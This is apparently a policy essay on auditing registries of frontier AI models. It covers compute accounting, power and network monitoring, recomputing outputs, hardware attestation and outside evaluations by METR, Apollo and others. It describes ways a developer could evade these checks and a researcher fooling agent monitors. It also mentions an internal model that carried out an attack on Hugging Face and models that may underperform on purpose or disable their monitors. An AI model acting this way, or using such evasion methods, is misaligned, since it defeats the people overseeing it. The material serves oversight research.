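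The company can reduce the danger by keeping locations and access grants in a separate database, recording every search, and giving agents no general permission to read it. It could also add decoy entries for models that don't exist, so that any attempt to open one raises an alarm. OpenAI plans to use similar tripwires in its research systems. An auditor would need a sealed list of the decoys to avoid mistaking them for false entries.

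Restricting who can read the registry makes a good case for keeping a full one despite the risk of theft, but it also means fewer employees can notice that a model they use isn't listed, which is one of the better ways to find missing models. A reasonable compromise would let any employee submit the hash of a model they are using and learn only whether it has an entry. That answer would be of very little use to a thief, but it would give an engineer whose model had no entry something specific to report.

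## Checks that do not rely on the developer's records

An engineer can report an unregistered model only if she knows it is running. If a few people run a hidden model and keep its jobs out of the logs, an auditor has to look for traces they can't easily edit, such as the number of chips in the building, the electricity the chips draw, the data that leaves the site and the text the model writes.

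Most methods for reading such traces come from research on international agreements, in which one country wants to check that another isn't secretly developing a powerful model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A registry auditor also has to look for much smaller projects, because a handful of chips may be enough to run a dangerous variant.

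### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares a company's total computing capacity with how the company says it used that capacity. For example, a hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. It declares 40 million for training, 20 million for inference (running models), 3 million for evaluations and 7 million of idle time, for a total of 70 million. The missing 2 million chip-hours are 2.8% of its capacity. One copy of a model running continuously on eight chips uses 5,760 chip-hours in 30 days, so the missing time could have run about 347 copies.

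The gap could also be a measurement error. If the total is accurate only to within 3%, it may be off by 2.16 million chip-hours, which is more than the gap itself. The undeclared work could then be anywhere from zero to almost 4.2 million chip-hours, enough to run 722 copies. To detect a single eight-chip copy, the auditor would need an error below 0.008%. The most useful result is therefore an upper limit on hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives such a limit from a record of power draw, using deliberately cautious assumptions.

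The declared hours may also be false. The developer in the example could close the gap by declaring 9 million hours of idle time. Baker and colleagues describe other ways to inflate a declaration, such as claiming to have run one job several times or submitting code full of calculations that the chips never performed. An auditor can look for near-duplicate jobs and rerun samples of the work, but padded code is harder to catch.

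Even with an honest description of a job, an auditor can't calculate exactly how many chip-hours it took, because chips never reach their peak speed in practice. Suppose the declared training took 6 × 10^25 operations on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At 42% of peak, the run would take the declared 40 million chip-hours, but at 50% it would take only 33 million. A developer that reached 50% without disclosing it would have nearly 7 million chip-hours to spare, more than three times the visible gap. Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor assume high efficiency, so that a developer gains nothing by understating it. If the auditor assumed 50%, an honest developer at 42% would have nearly 7 million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such developers technical help to become more efficient.

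The auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw, but this can exceed the declared total because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest developer could blame repetition for a third of its chips' work and use that third for something else. The paper still rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium, with less than a year of development needed. Inference doesn't normally involve this kind of repetition, so its operations are easier to count.

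### Who could supply the totals

A cloud provider can report how many chip-hours, the industry's usual billing unit, a developer rented. If a company owns its data centres, there are no rental records to check, but an inspector could count the chips and compare the number with the manufacturer's sales records. The count would show how much work the chips could have done, but not which of them were in use.

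Electricity meters can give an auditor evidence that does not come from the developer's records. Baker and colleagues suggest putting one on the power unit that feeds each server, protected by cameras and tamper-evident seals. A few standard meters could cover a whole data centre more cheaply, but the auditor would have to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment, which adds error. Measuring every chip separately would be most precise, but might require thousands of devices and a change to the design of the servers.

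Power is an imperfect measure of computation at any scale, because a chip's efficiency depends on its temperature and the type of calculation. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it found that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is large compared with the 2.8% gap the auditor is trying to explain. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside the chip that would count clock cycles or something similar. With these, the auditor would not have to estimate computation from power, but would have to trust the chip.

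Comparing several totals would be sensible. If the manufacturer sold the developer 105,000 chips and the inspector finds 100,000, the auditor can ask where the other 5,000 are, regardless of the meter readings.

### Snapshots of the weights

Total computing hours don't show which model used them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early solution as part of a plan for enforcing limits on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had arrived at those weights, and an inspector could later check that information against the snapshots. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

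A registry auditor could use the same snapshots more simply, by comparing them with the registered weights. A snapshot that matched none of them would be strong evidence of an unlisted model. But the snapshots would have to be frequent enough to catch a model that ran for only a few hours, and the developer must not be able to alter the software that takes them.

### Recomputing sampled outputs

An auditor can also confirm which model ran without changing the chips. The procedure has four steps.

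1. The developer's servers save each prompt and answer with the settings used, and sometimes a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations.
2. The auditor picks a random sample of answers afterwards.
3. The auditor loads the registered weights, after checking their hash, onto a machine that the developer doesn't control.
4. That machine processes each sampled prompt and answer, and the auditor compares the results with what the developer saved.

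A model writes an answer one token at a time, but the auditor's machine can check all the tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput of this parallel processing at three to five times that of generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which reports on a training project that used computers belonging to many untrusted participants, gives a figure of up to 100 times. The project's validators could check random batches, pay for valid work and penalise invalid work. Participants didn't know which batches the validators would check, so they had a reason to do all of them properly.

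Two computers often produce different numbers from the same model, which complicates the comparison. This happens because chips round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a chip keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds up enormous quantities of numbers, in an order that depends on the chip, the software version and the number of requests the server handles together (the batch size). A tiny difference can change which of two closely ranked words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same prompt, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different answers.

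Auditors can either tolerate these differences or reproduce them exactly. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerates them. It saves the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. The auditor's machine recalculates the values and accepts the answer if the differences stay below fixed limits. In the paper's tests, the method correctly distinguished four models and detected changed prompts, with no false alarms or misses across different chips and software. One set of tests used 400 prompts, and zero errors in 400 independent trials would still be consistent with a true error rate of about 0.7%. The saved values take up little space, at 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 terabytes for a trillion tokens.

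Ong and colleagues say that with TOPLOC, slight changes from fine-tuning are much harder to detect than a switch to another model. This is TOPLOC's main weakness, and it is serious for a registry. A helpful-only variant can be a slightly fine-tuned version of a registered model, so the test might confuse the two.

Karvonen and colleagues propose two methods. Token-DiFR relies on the random numbers a model uses to choose among likely words. If the auditor generates them from the same starting number, or seed, more than 98% of the tokens match. In their tests, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000. Activation-DiFR compares compressed internal calculations and needed two tokens to detect the 4-bit version.

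Differences between chips make both methods less sensitive. For one of the three models tested, Token-DiFR could not reliably detect a small change in the randomness setting when the honest examples came from two kinds of chip. The problem disappeared when the auditor's chip matched the provider's. For the same model, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token to detect one kind of compression on matching chips and 7.25 bytes on different chips, about 26 times as much.

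How well these methods work also depends on the cheater's motive. They were designed mainly for customers who suspect a provider of serving a cheaper model than the one they paid for. A provider could let any model write the text and then run that text through the promised model to get a genuine fingerprint, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would use the computing power the provider wanted to save. A developer hiding a helpful-only model isn't trying to save computing power, so it might do this anyway, and TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR would both accept the fingerprint. Token-DiFR is a better defence because it also checks that the registered model would have chosen those words, but the auditor must set the seeds or know that the developer fixed them in advance.

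### Reproducing the rounding errors

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that much of the apparent randomness has a definite cause. Repeated calculations on popular, unmodified software gave identical results to the last bit whenever the chip type, software, number format and batch size stayed the same. The only true randomness found came from certain routines for compressed models. The developer would therefore need to record one extra number, the batch size, each time the model ran. An auditor could then require an exact match, leaving no margin of error that a developer could use to cheat.

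The rounding errors can also reveal hidden work. If a developer adds unregistered requests to a batch of ten and reports only the ten, the larger batch may change the rounding in the reported answers. The test is far from complete, because neighbouring batch sizes sometimes give the same result, and in one mode the differences vanished for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens. It would also miss a hidden model running on a separate machine.

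The auditor may not need the developer's type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips, and used it to reproduce a complete pass through a model with four billion parameters. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes simulators that matched NVIDIA hardware in all of 100,000 small matrix multiplications, but leaves building them into a whole model to future work. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) traces the differences between chip generations to the circuits that multiply matrices. These circuits also cause differences between AMD's chips, and Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) conclude in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that no software setting can remove the differences. Their simulators matched the hardware on 10 million sets of random inputs. However, frontier developers run far larger models than the one Cankaya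 reproduced, and run them on many chips at once.

Two other approaches avoid giving the auditor the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a particular model without revealing the model. According to Ong and colleagues, one such system would need about 41 days of computing to produce and check a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model. Fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers alone, takes much less computing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) limits each audit to a few hundred tokens, but the auditor needs a known genuine copy of the model for comparison. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that a provider can train one model to imitate another's fingerprint. A frontier developer has the skill to do this, so a registry auditor should insist on using the weights.

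Auditors can recompute training too, by rerunning the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could splice together records from different runs, or submit code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data instead of training the model. Their suggested defences include a random starting point and data order that the auditor can verify, and a test of whether each checkpoint shows memorisation of its most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent.

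### Signed statements from the hardware

Hardware attestation is a chip's signed statement about the software it has started. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each program before running it. Using a secret key stored by the manufacturer, it then signs the hashes and a random number from the auditor, which shows that the statement is new. If an approved program also hashes the model's weights as it loads them, the statement can link that chip to a specific registry entry.

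According to Baker and colleagues, some of the necessary security features are already common in AI chips, but difficult problems remain. A developer might disguise one workload as another after the approved software starts, and a chip's supplier might have left a backdoor. Companies might also have to replace older, less secure chips. Unlike a statistical test, attestation has no natural error rate, because its reliability depends on whether anyone has stolen the key or broken the design.

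*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor that issues a signed receipt for each workload. If the receipts from every chip added up to a site's full capacity, including idle time, the developer would have accounted for all its chips there. This would be the strongest check for missing models, because a hidden model would have to run on a chip whose receipts were incomplete. In April 2026, however, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the project as at an early design stage.

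### Looking for undeclared work

Training and inference produce different patterns of chip activity, which an outside sensor can detect. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one NVIDIA H200 chip and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Training was particularly easy to recognise when the chip updated the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) instead uses readings that chips already report through software, which adds no overhead. But Gargiulo points out that an operator can fake or replay such readings.

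Both methods did worse against some disguises. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the software readings gave 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but that the detection rate fell to 43% for one diluted form of adapter training. For a similar disguise, Gargiulo's main test detected between 48% and 88% of cases, and a second test for the weight updates raised this to at least 98%. Such failures matter for a registry because a developer can make a helpful-only model by training an adapter, which takes little compute.

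Kimpson used a different approach that doesn't require examples of cheating. He clamped a current sensor around a power cable, recorded the chip doing its declared work, and had a program flag anything that differed from that recording. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually about three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip, but 100,000 chips with the same alarm rate would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An auditor would have to combine signals or investigate only persistent alarms. Kimpson also used a small model and didn't test the detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise to defeat it.

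The reference recording is another weak point, because an operator who secretly trains a model while the auditor records "declared" work teaches the detector to accept training. Kimpson divided his continuous recordings into five-second windows and used 340 of them to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training made the detector miss every part of one hidden training run. It still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. The auditor therefore needs complete control of the chip during the recording.

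Measuring a whole site's power use at one meter would be cheaper than measuring individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site's power use as one dominant training run on top of many smaller ones. The smaller runs cause power fluctuations at frequencies similar to the main run's, so a busy site's signal is harder to interpret than a single chip's.

All of these methods look for hidden training. They might catch a team making an unregistered variant, but once the variant is answering requests, its power draw may look much like that of a registered model of the same size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the techniques converge.

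### Watching the network

An auditor can also monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that sits on every connection to the outside world and hashes all the traffic. The developer keeps the original data. The auditor then picks some of the hashes, and the developer has to produce the matching data and show that declared work explains it. The device also scrambles details that could carry hidden messages, such as the exact timing of data packets.

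Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device, which is still only a design, to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

The design is weak for internal deployment because it aims to stop a company from getting the results of hidden work out of the data centre, not to prevent the work. An unregistered model that improves a successor's training data may never need to send anything out, because the successor is training in the same data centre. The successor's weights or answers would eventually leave, but the auditor could find that declared work fully explained them.

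Taps between servers inside the building would capture more data. At 100 gigabytes per second, however, one tap would fill a terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues say that how to confirm from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem. They also suggest filling most of a cluster's memory with random data and then asking the cluster to return it. A cluster that returned all of it would have little room in memory for a hidden model at that moment.

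### Which questions the checks answer

| Check | Does the listed model exist as described? | Is any model missing? | Is the model shown the one in use? | Are access and uses recorded truly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | No | Limits the amount of hidden work | No | No |
| Weight snapshots | Confirms the weights | Can catch an unlisted model in memory | Yes, at the time of the snapshot | No |
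| Recomputing outputs | Confirms the weights, with difficulty for close variants | No | Yes, for the sampled answers | Uses only, if the auditor reads the samples |
| Hardware attestation | Confirms the weights and approved software | Only if every chip has to report | Yes, for the chips that report | No |
| Workload classification | No | Can catch hidden training | No | Separates training from other work |
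| Network monitoring | No | Can catch unexplained traffic | Only with recomputation | Uses only, if the auditor reads the traffic |

The last column is the weakest. A model uses the same weights and similar power whether it is drawing a chart or rewriting the filter that selects training data, so none of these checks shows what a model was used for unless the auditor also examines its inputs or outputs. Even then, a prompt wouldn't show who else had permission to use the model.

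### Secrecy, tampering and computers elsewhere

Developers will object to handing over prompts and weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues would keep the sensitive data in a small "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The auditor's program would run there and send out only a limited answer, such as whether the sampled outputs came from the registered weights. The same arrangement could show how models are used, for instance by counting the sampled jobs that changed training code. In the network design, the auditor receives only hashes, and the developer can watch every bit the device sends. These protections don't hide everything, because compute accounting reveals how a company divides its computing power.

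Tampering is a harder problem because the developer owns the building and could run a cable around a meter or power some chips from a backup generator. Inspectors can look for hidden cables and compare the metered power with the heat that the cooling system removes. Developers may also suspect the auditor's equipment, so Baker and colleagues would let them take apart a random sample of the devices, as the owners of nuclear sites can. Cankaya and colleagues go further and avoid any processor that both sides have to trust, citing a survey which found that no single technique can assure a chip's integrity against a highly capable attacker. These precautions are designed for rival governments. For most audits of a company under domestic law, seals, cameras and surprise visits would probably be enough.

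The strongest objection is that a developer could run the hidden model somewhere else. The missing 2 million chip-hours in the example equal about 2,800 chips running for a month, which a company might rent through a subsidiary or a foreign cloud provider. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem out of their design. Chip sales records, satellite images and intelligence work can help find large hidden data centres, but none of them would reveal eight rented chips running a stolen or unregistered copy.

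For a project that small, the auditor depends on employees to come forward. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use now. To protect informants, they suggest that relevant employees each visit the auditor's office for the same length of time, so the company can't tell which of them reported something.

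## What outside assessors have been shown since 2025

Most of those physical checks are still research projects, so outside assessors have relied on what AI companies chose to show them. Since 2025, that has included unreleased models and the reasoning those models write before answering. Anyone who relies on an assessor's report needs to know how the assessor could tell that it had the right model and that the company had left no others out.

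### Testing one model at a time

An outside assessment usually begins when a developer is about to release a product. The developer names the model and lets the assessor query it over the internet. The assessor never holds the weight file, so it can't compute the file's hash and compare it with the hash of the company's copy.

METR went a little further with GPT-5 in August 2025 by asking OpenAI a set of questions that METR called an assurance checklist. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that the model's test results weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged the model unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. It could examine the reasoning itself, but it had to take OpenAI's answers on trust. An assessor can use a checklist to ask whether the company has a stronger model elsewhere,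 but has no way to test the answer if it is "no".

The questions became a regular part of METR's work. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. The list doesn't include the more capable internal model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, which began 15 days after METR published the post. METR's job was to evaluate Sol, so the omission isn't a flaw in its work.

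Sometimes the assessor doesn't get the final version. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, lists its assessments in *Scheming research*. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it tested a near-final checkpoint that it describes as representative of the model. A hash can't confirm that description, but the developer could supply the lineage record or let Apollo repeat a few tests on the released model. Apollo also examined a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to provide a formal assessment. Being able to decline is useful for an assessor, since a company may otherwise get credit just for letting someone test its model.

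METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about its own models. METR's *Featured Research* lists a review in October 2025 of a pilot report on sabotage, one in March 2026 of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and one in May 2026 of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A reviewer who starts from a company's report starts with the models the company chose to cover. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, so the review could have been out of date when it appeared, even if it was right about every model it covered.

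METR set a clearer boundary in its review of Anthropic's August report by drawing its conclusion about "July 15th models". With a dated registry, an auditor could look up which models existed on 15 July and check whether the report had covered them. Without one, a reader would struggle to tell whether even Model 2, a codenamed model that METR has discussed publicly, had finished training by that date. The Indian Express says only that Anthropic finished training it in July.

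### The pilot with four companies

METR's *November 2025 progress report* set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. This gives a company less control over what is assessed, because it can't satisfy the assessor by presenting only the model it is about to sell.

METR tried the plan in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot had four steps.

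1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. It also provided non-public information about their capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have the rest removed or made anonymous.
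4. METR wrote one public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment period ended. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

That conclusion depends on METR having seen each company's most capable agents. METR doesn't explain in its executive summary how it confirmed this, or whether the companies put it in writing. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), its evidence did include statements that the companies hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR could ask for an equally specific statement here, for instance that on 16 March the company had no model, running or stored, that scored higher on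 an agreed set of tests than those it had shown METR.

A missing model could also undermine METR's findings about safeguards. METR found that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives monitors something to read. It based this partly on information about how the companies had designed their most capable models. If a company had left out a stronger model that reasoned mostly in its internal calculations, METR's finding would have been correct only for the weaker models it saw.

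The rules also let a participant withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore know that four companies finished the pilot, but can't tell whether a fifth began it. A company with worrying results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw.

METR disclosed that it had noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, had avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and had dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It attributed this caution partly to its need for good working relationships. That is understandable in a voluntary pilot, where a company can refuse to take part again with little consequence for itself, leaving METR without most of its evidence.

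In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Someone with that much access to internal systems could perhaps also have looked for models missing from Anthropic's account, but this researcher's task was to test the monitors.

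### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next large exercise, from August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had to measure progress over several years, so it needed scores for many models, not just the best one. According to The Indian Express, the models included three recent internal ones and one from 2022 that Anthropic never released. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR used test scores for every model Anthropic has built. If that is right, METR had something close to an inventory of Anthropic's models, or at least of those Anthropic had tested.

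The unreleased models made a large difference to the result. The commentator thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from a single jump with Mythos. thezvi also reports that adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times. A company could therefore make its progress look slower by leaving out its newest models, or faster by leaving out disappointing ones. Anthropic had said in August that it hadn't reached its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and then supplied data that weakened that claim, which is some evidence that it wasn't choosing models to suit its case.

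CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* describes METR's sources as confidential research, interviews and performance data. Rodriguez also mentions data on training, and says that METR's access was limited but greater than METR had expected. This access isn't the same as a test for missing models, and neither account mentions a search of Anthropic's storage or job logs. The interviews offered some protection, because a researcher asked about her work might well have mentioned a model that wasn't in the data. METR would then have had to match the name she used to one of Anthropic's codenames.

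The publication rules were better than the pilot's. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly which conclusions rest on redacted evidence.

METR has since proposed a fuller way to inform the public about the danger that developers will lose control of their models. METR wants developers to help it produce evidence on three subjects:

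- alignment, by analysing incidents inside the company and asking whether training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour;
- control, by examining whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them;
- the effect of AI on the speed of research.

The public would learn more from each of the three than from a test of one product. But an analysis of incidents starts with the ones the company noticed, and the company might record none from a model it doesn't monitor. METR would need a complete list of deployments to know whether a low number of recorded incidents meant that few had occurred.

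### Working inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for weeks or months and can follow a model through training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, and that testing the model alone can't establish this.

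Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to embed evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise, which included "employee-like access". Six days later Anthropic appointed the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. The company wants them to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments and to identify its blind spots.

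An evaluator with that access could find an unlisted model by hearing its name in a meeting or noticing its jobs on a cluster. But if 20 people work on a secret model, the company can give an evaluator everything a typical engineer sees without revealing the model. To find it, the evaluator would need to start with the permissions of the staff who run the clusters, or with a list of the projects that most employees can't see. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

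OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety of AI models. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI promises access to some of the resources its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. The agreements differ a good deal.

Apollo has the broadest brief. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will be able to query intermediate checkpoints and examine training-run results, but only for agreed models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons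 of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

One of the four claims Apollo will examine is that models have not attempted this kind of subversion during internal use. Apollo's access seems too narrow to support such a broad claim, because it could find nothing in any transcript from the agreed models while a model outside the agreement was disabling its monitor. To support the claim as OpenAI words it, Apollo would need to know every model that staff had used internally and have some basis for generalising to those it hadn't examined.

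METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let METR sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Assessing the largest run is better than assessing one OpenAI selects, because it leaves OpenAI less choice. However, METR would still need the size of every other run to confirm that this one is the largest, and a smaller run could produce a more dangerous model. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. The scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, has not yet been agreed.

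Transluce will spend about six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, using selected released and unreleased models. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Goodfire's staff will study models' internal calculations during training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

| Exercise | Who chose the models | What the assessor sees | What it can publish | Test for missing models |
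|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | Two versions, raw reasoning, answers to questions | A post that OpenAI approved | None described |
| METR's pilot, February–March 2026 | Each company, asked for its most capable | Internal models, raw reasoning, information on use and monitoring | A joint report; companies could redact their information or withdraw | None described |
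| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Anthropic | Scores for unreleased models, research data, interviews | Main conclusions and a description of important redactions | None described |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Still to be settled | Access comparable to an employee's | No agreed standard | Possible with that access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed with OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and training records | Two reports, with redactions that Apollo can explain | Outside the announced scope |
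| METR at OpenAI | Agreed: the largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after redaction | Outside the announced scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests | Findings, except on internal-only models | Outside the announced scope |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Models' internal calculations | Some findings as the work progresses | Outside the announced scope |

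Critics of the OpenAI agreements have focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be one of the best places to find the name of an unlisted model. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of the assessor's team and choose the staff they meet.

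Apollo's rules could affect how it checks a registry. Suppose an engineer mentions a model that isn't on the agreed list. If OpenAI hasn't approved her as a contact, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her. Even if it has, Apollo can't publish what she said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know there was a gap, but they might not learn that it concerned a missing model.

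OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Some limits are reasonable, since a team with unrestricted access to a frontier developer would be a target for spies. The agreements are still an advance on testing a finished product, because the assessors will see checkpoints and records from training. But the agreements don't make any of the four assessors responsible for checking that OpenAI has accounted for all its models.

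### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, the investigators spent six days on site.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in a public letter. They denied that the firings had anything to do with the researchers raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

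The researchers call the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

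Outsiders can't test either account of the dispute because OpenAI hasn't said what information the three mishandled. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't end the relationship. In November it chose METR as one of four assessors, though for a narrower assessment than METR wanted.

Whoever is right, employees now have a reason to be careful with outside assessors, and they are the people most likely to know about a model missing from a list. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three had already warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. A company needs rules about what staff can share, but it could reduce the damage by stating in each agreement that any employee may tell the assessor that a model exists, even if the details remain confidential.

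### Who pays the assessors

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, but told AFP that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources (*Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture announced a partnership in December 2025 and have a joint business group as part of it.

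On the day of Accenture's appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for an independent evaluator. AI companies shouldn't own or govern it, it shouldn't have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition unless the joint group is too small to count as significant. In the arrangement's favour, it isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. A second evaluator might notice something Accenture overlooked or was reluctant to pursue.

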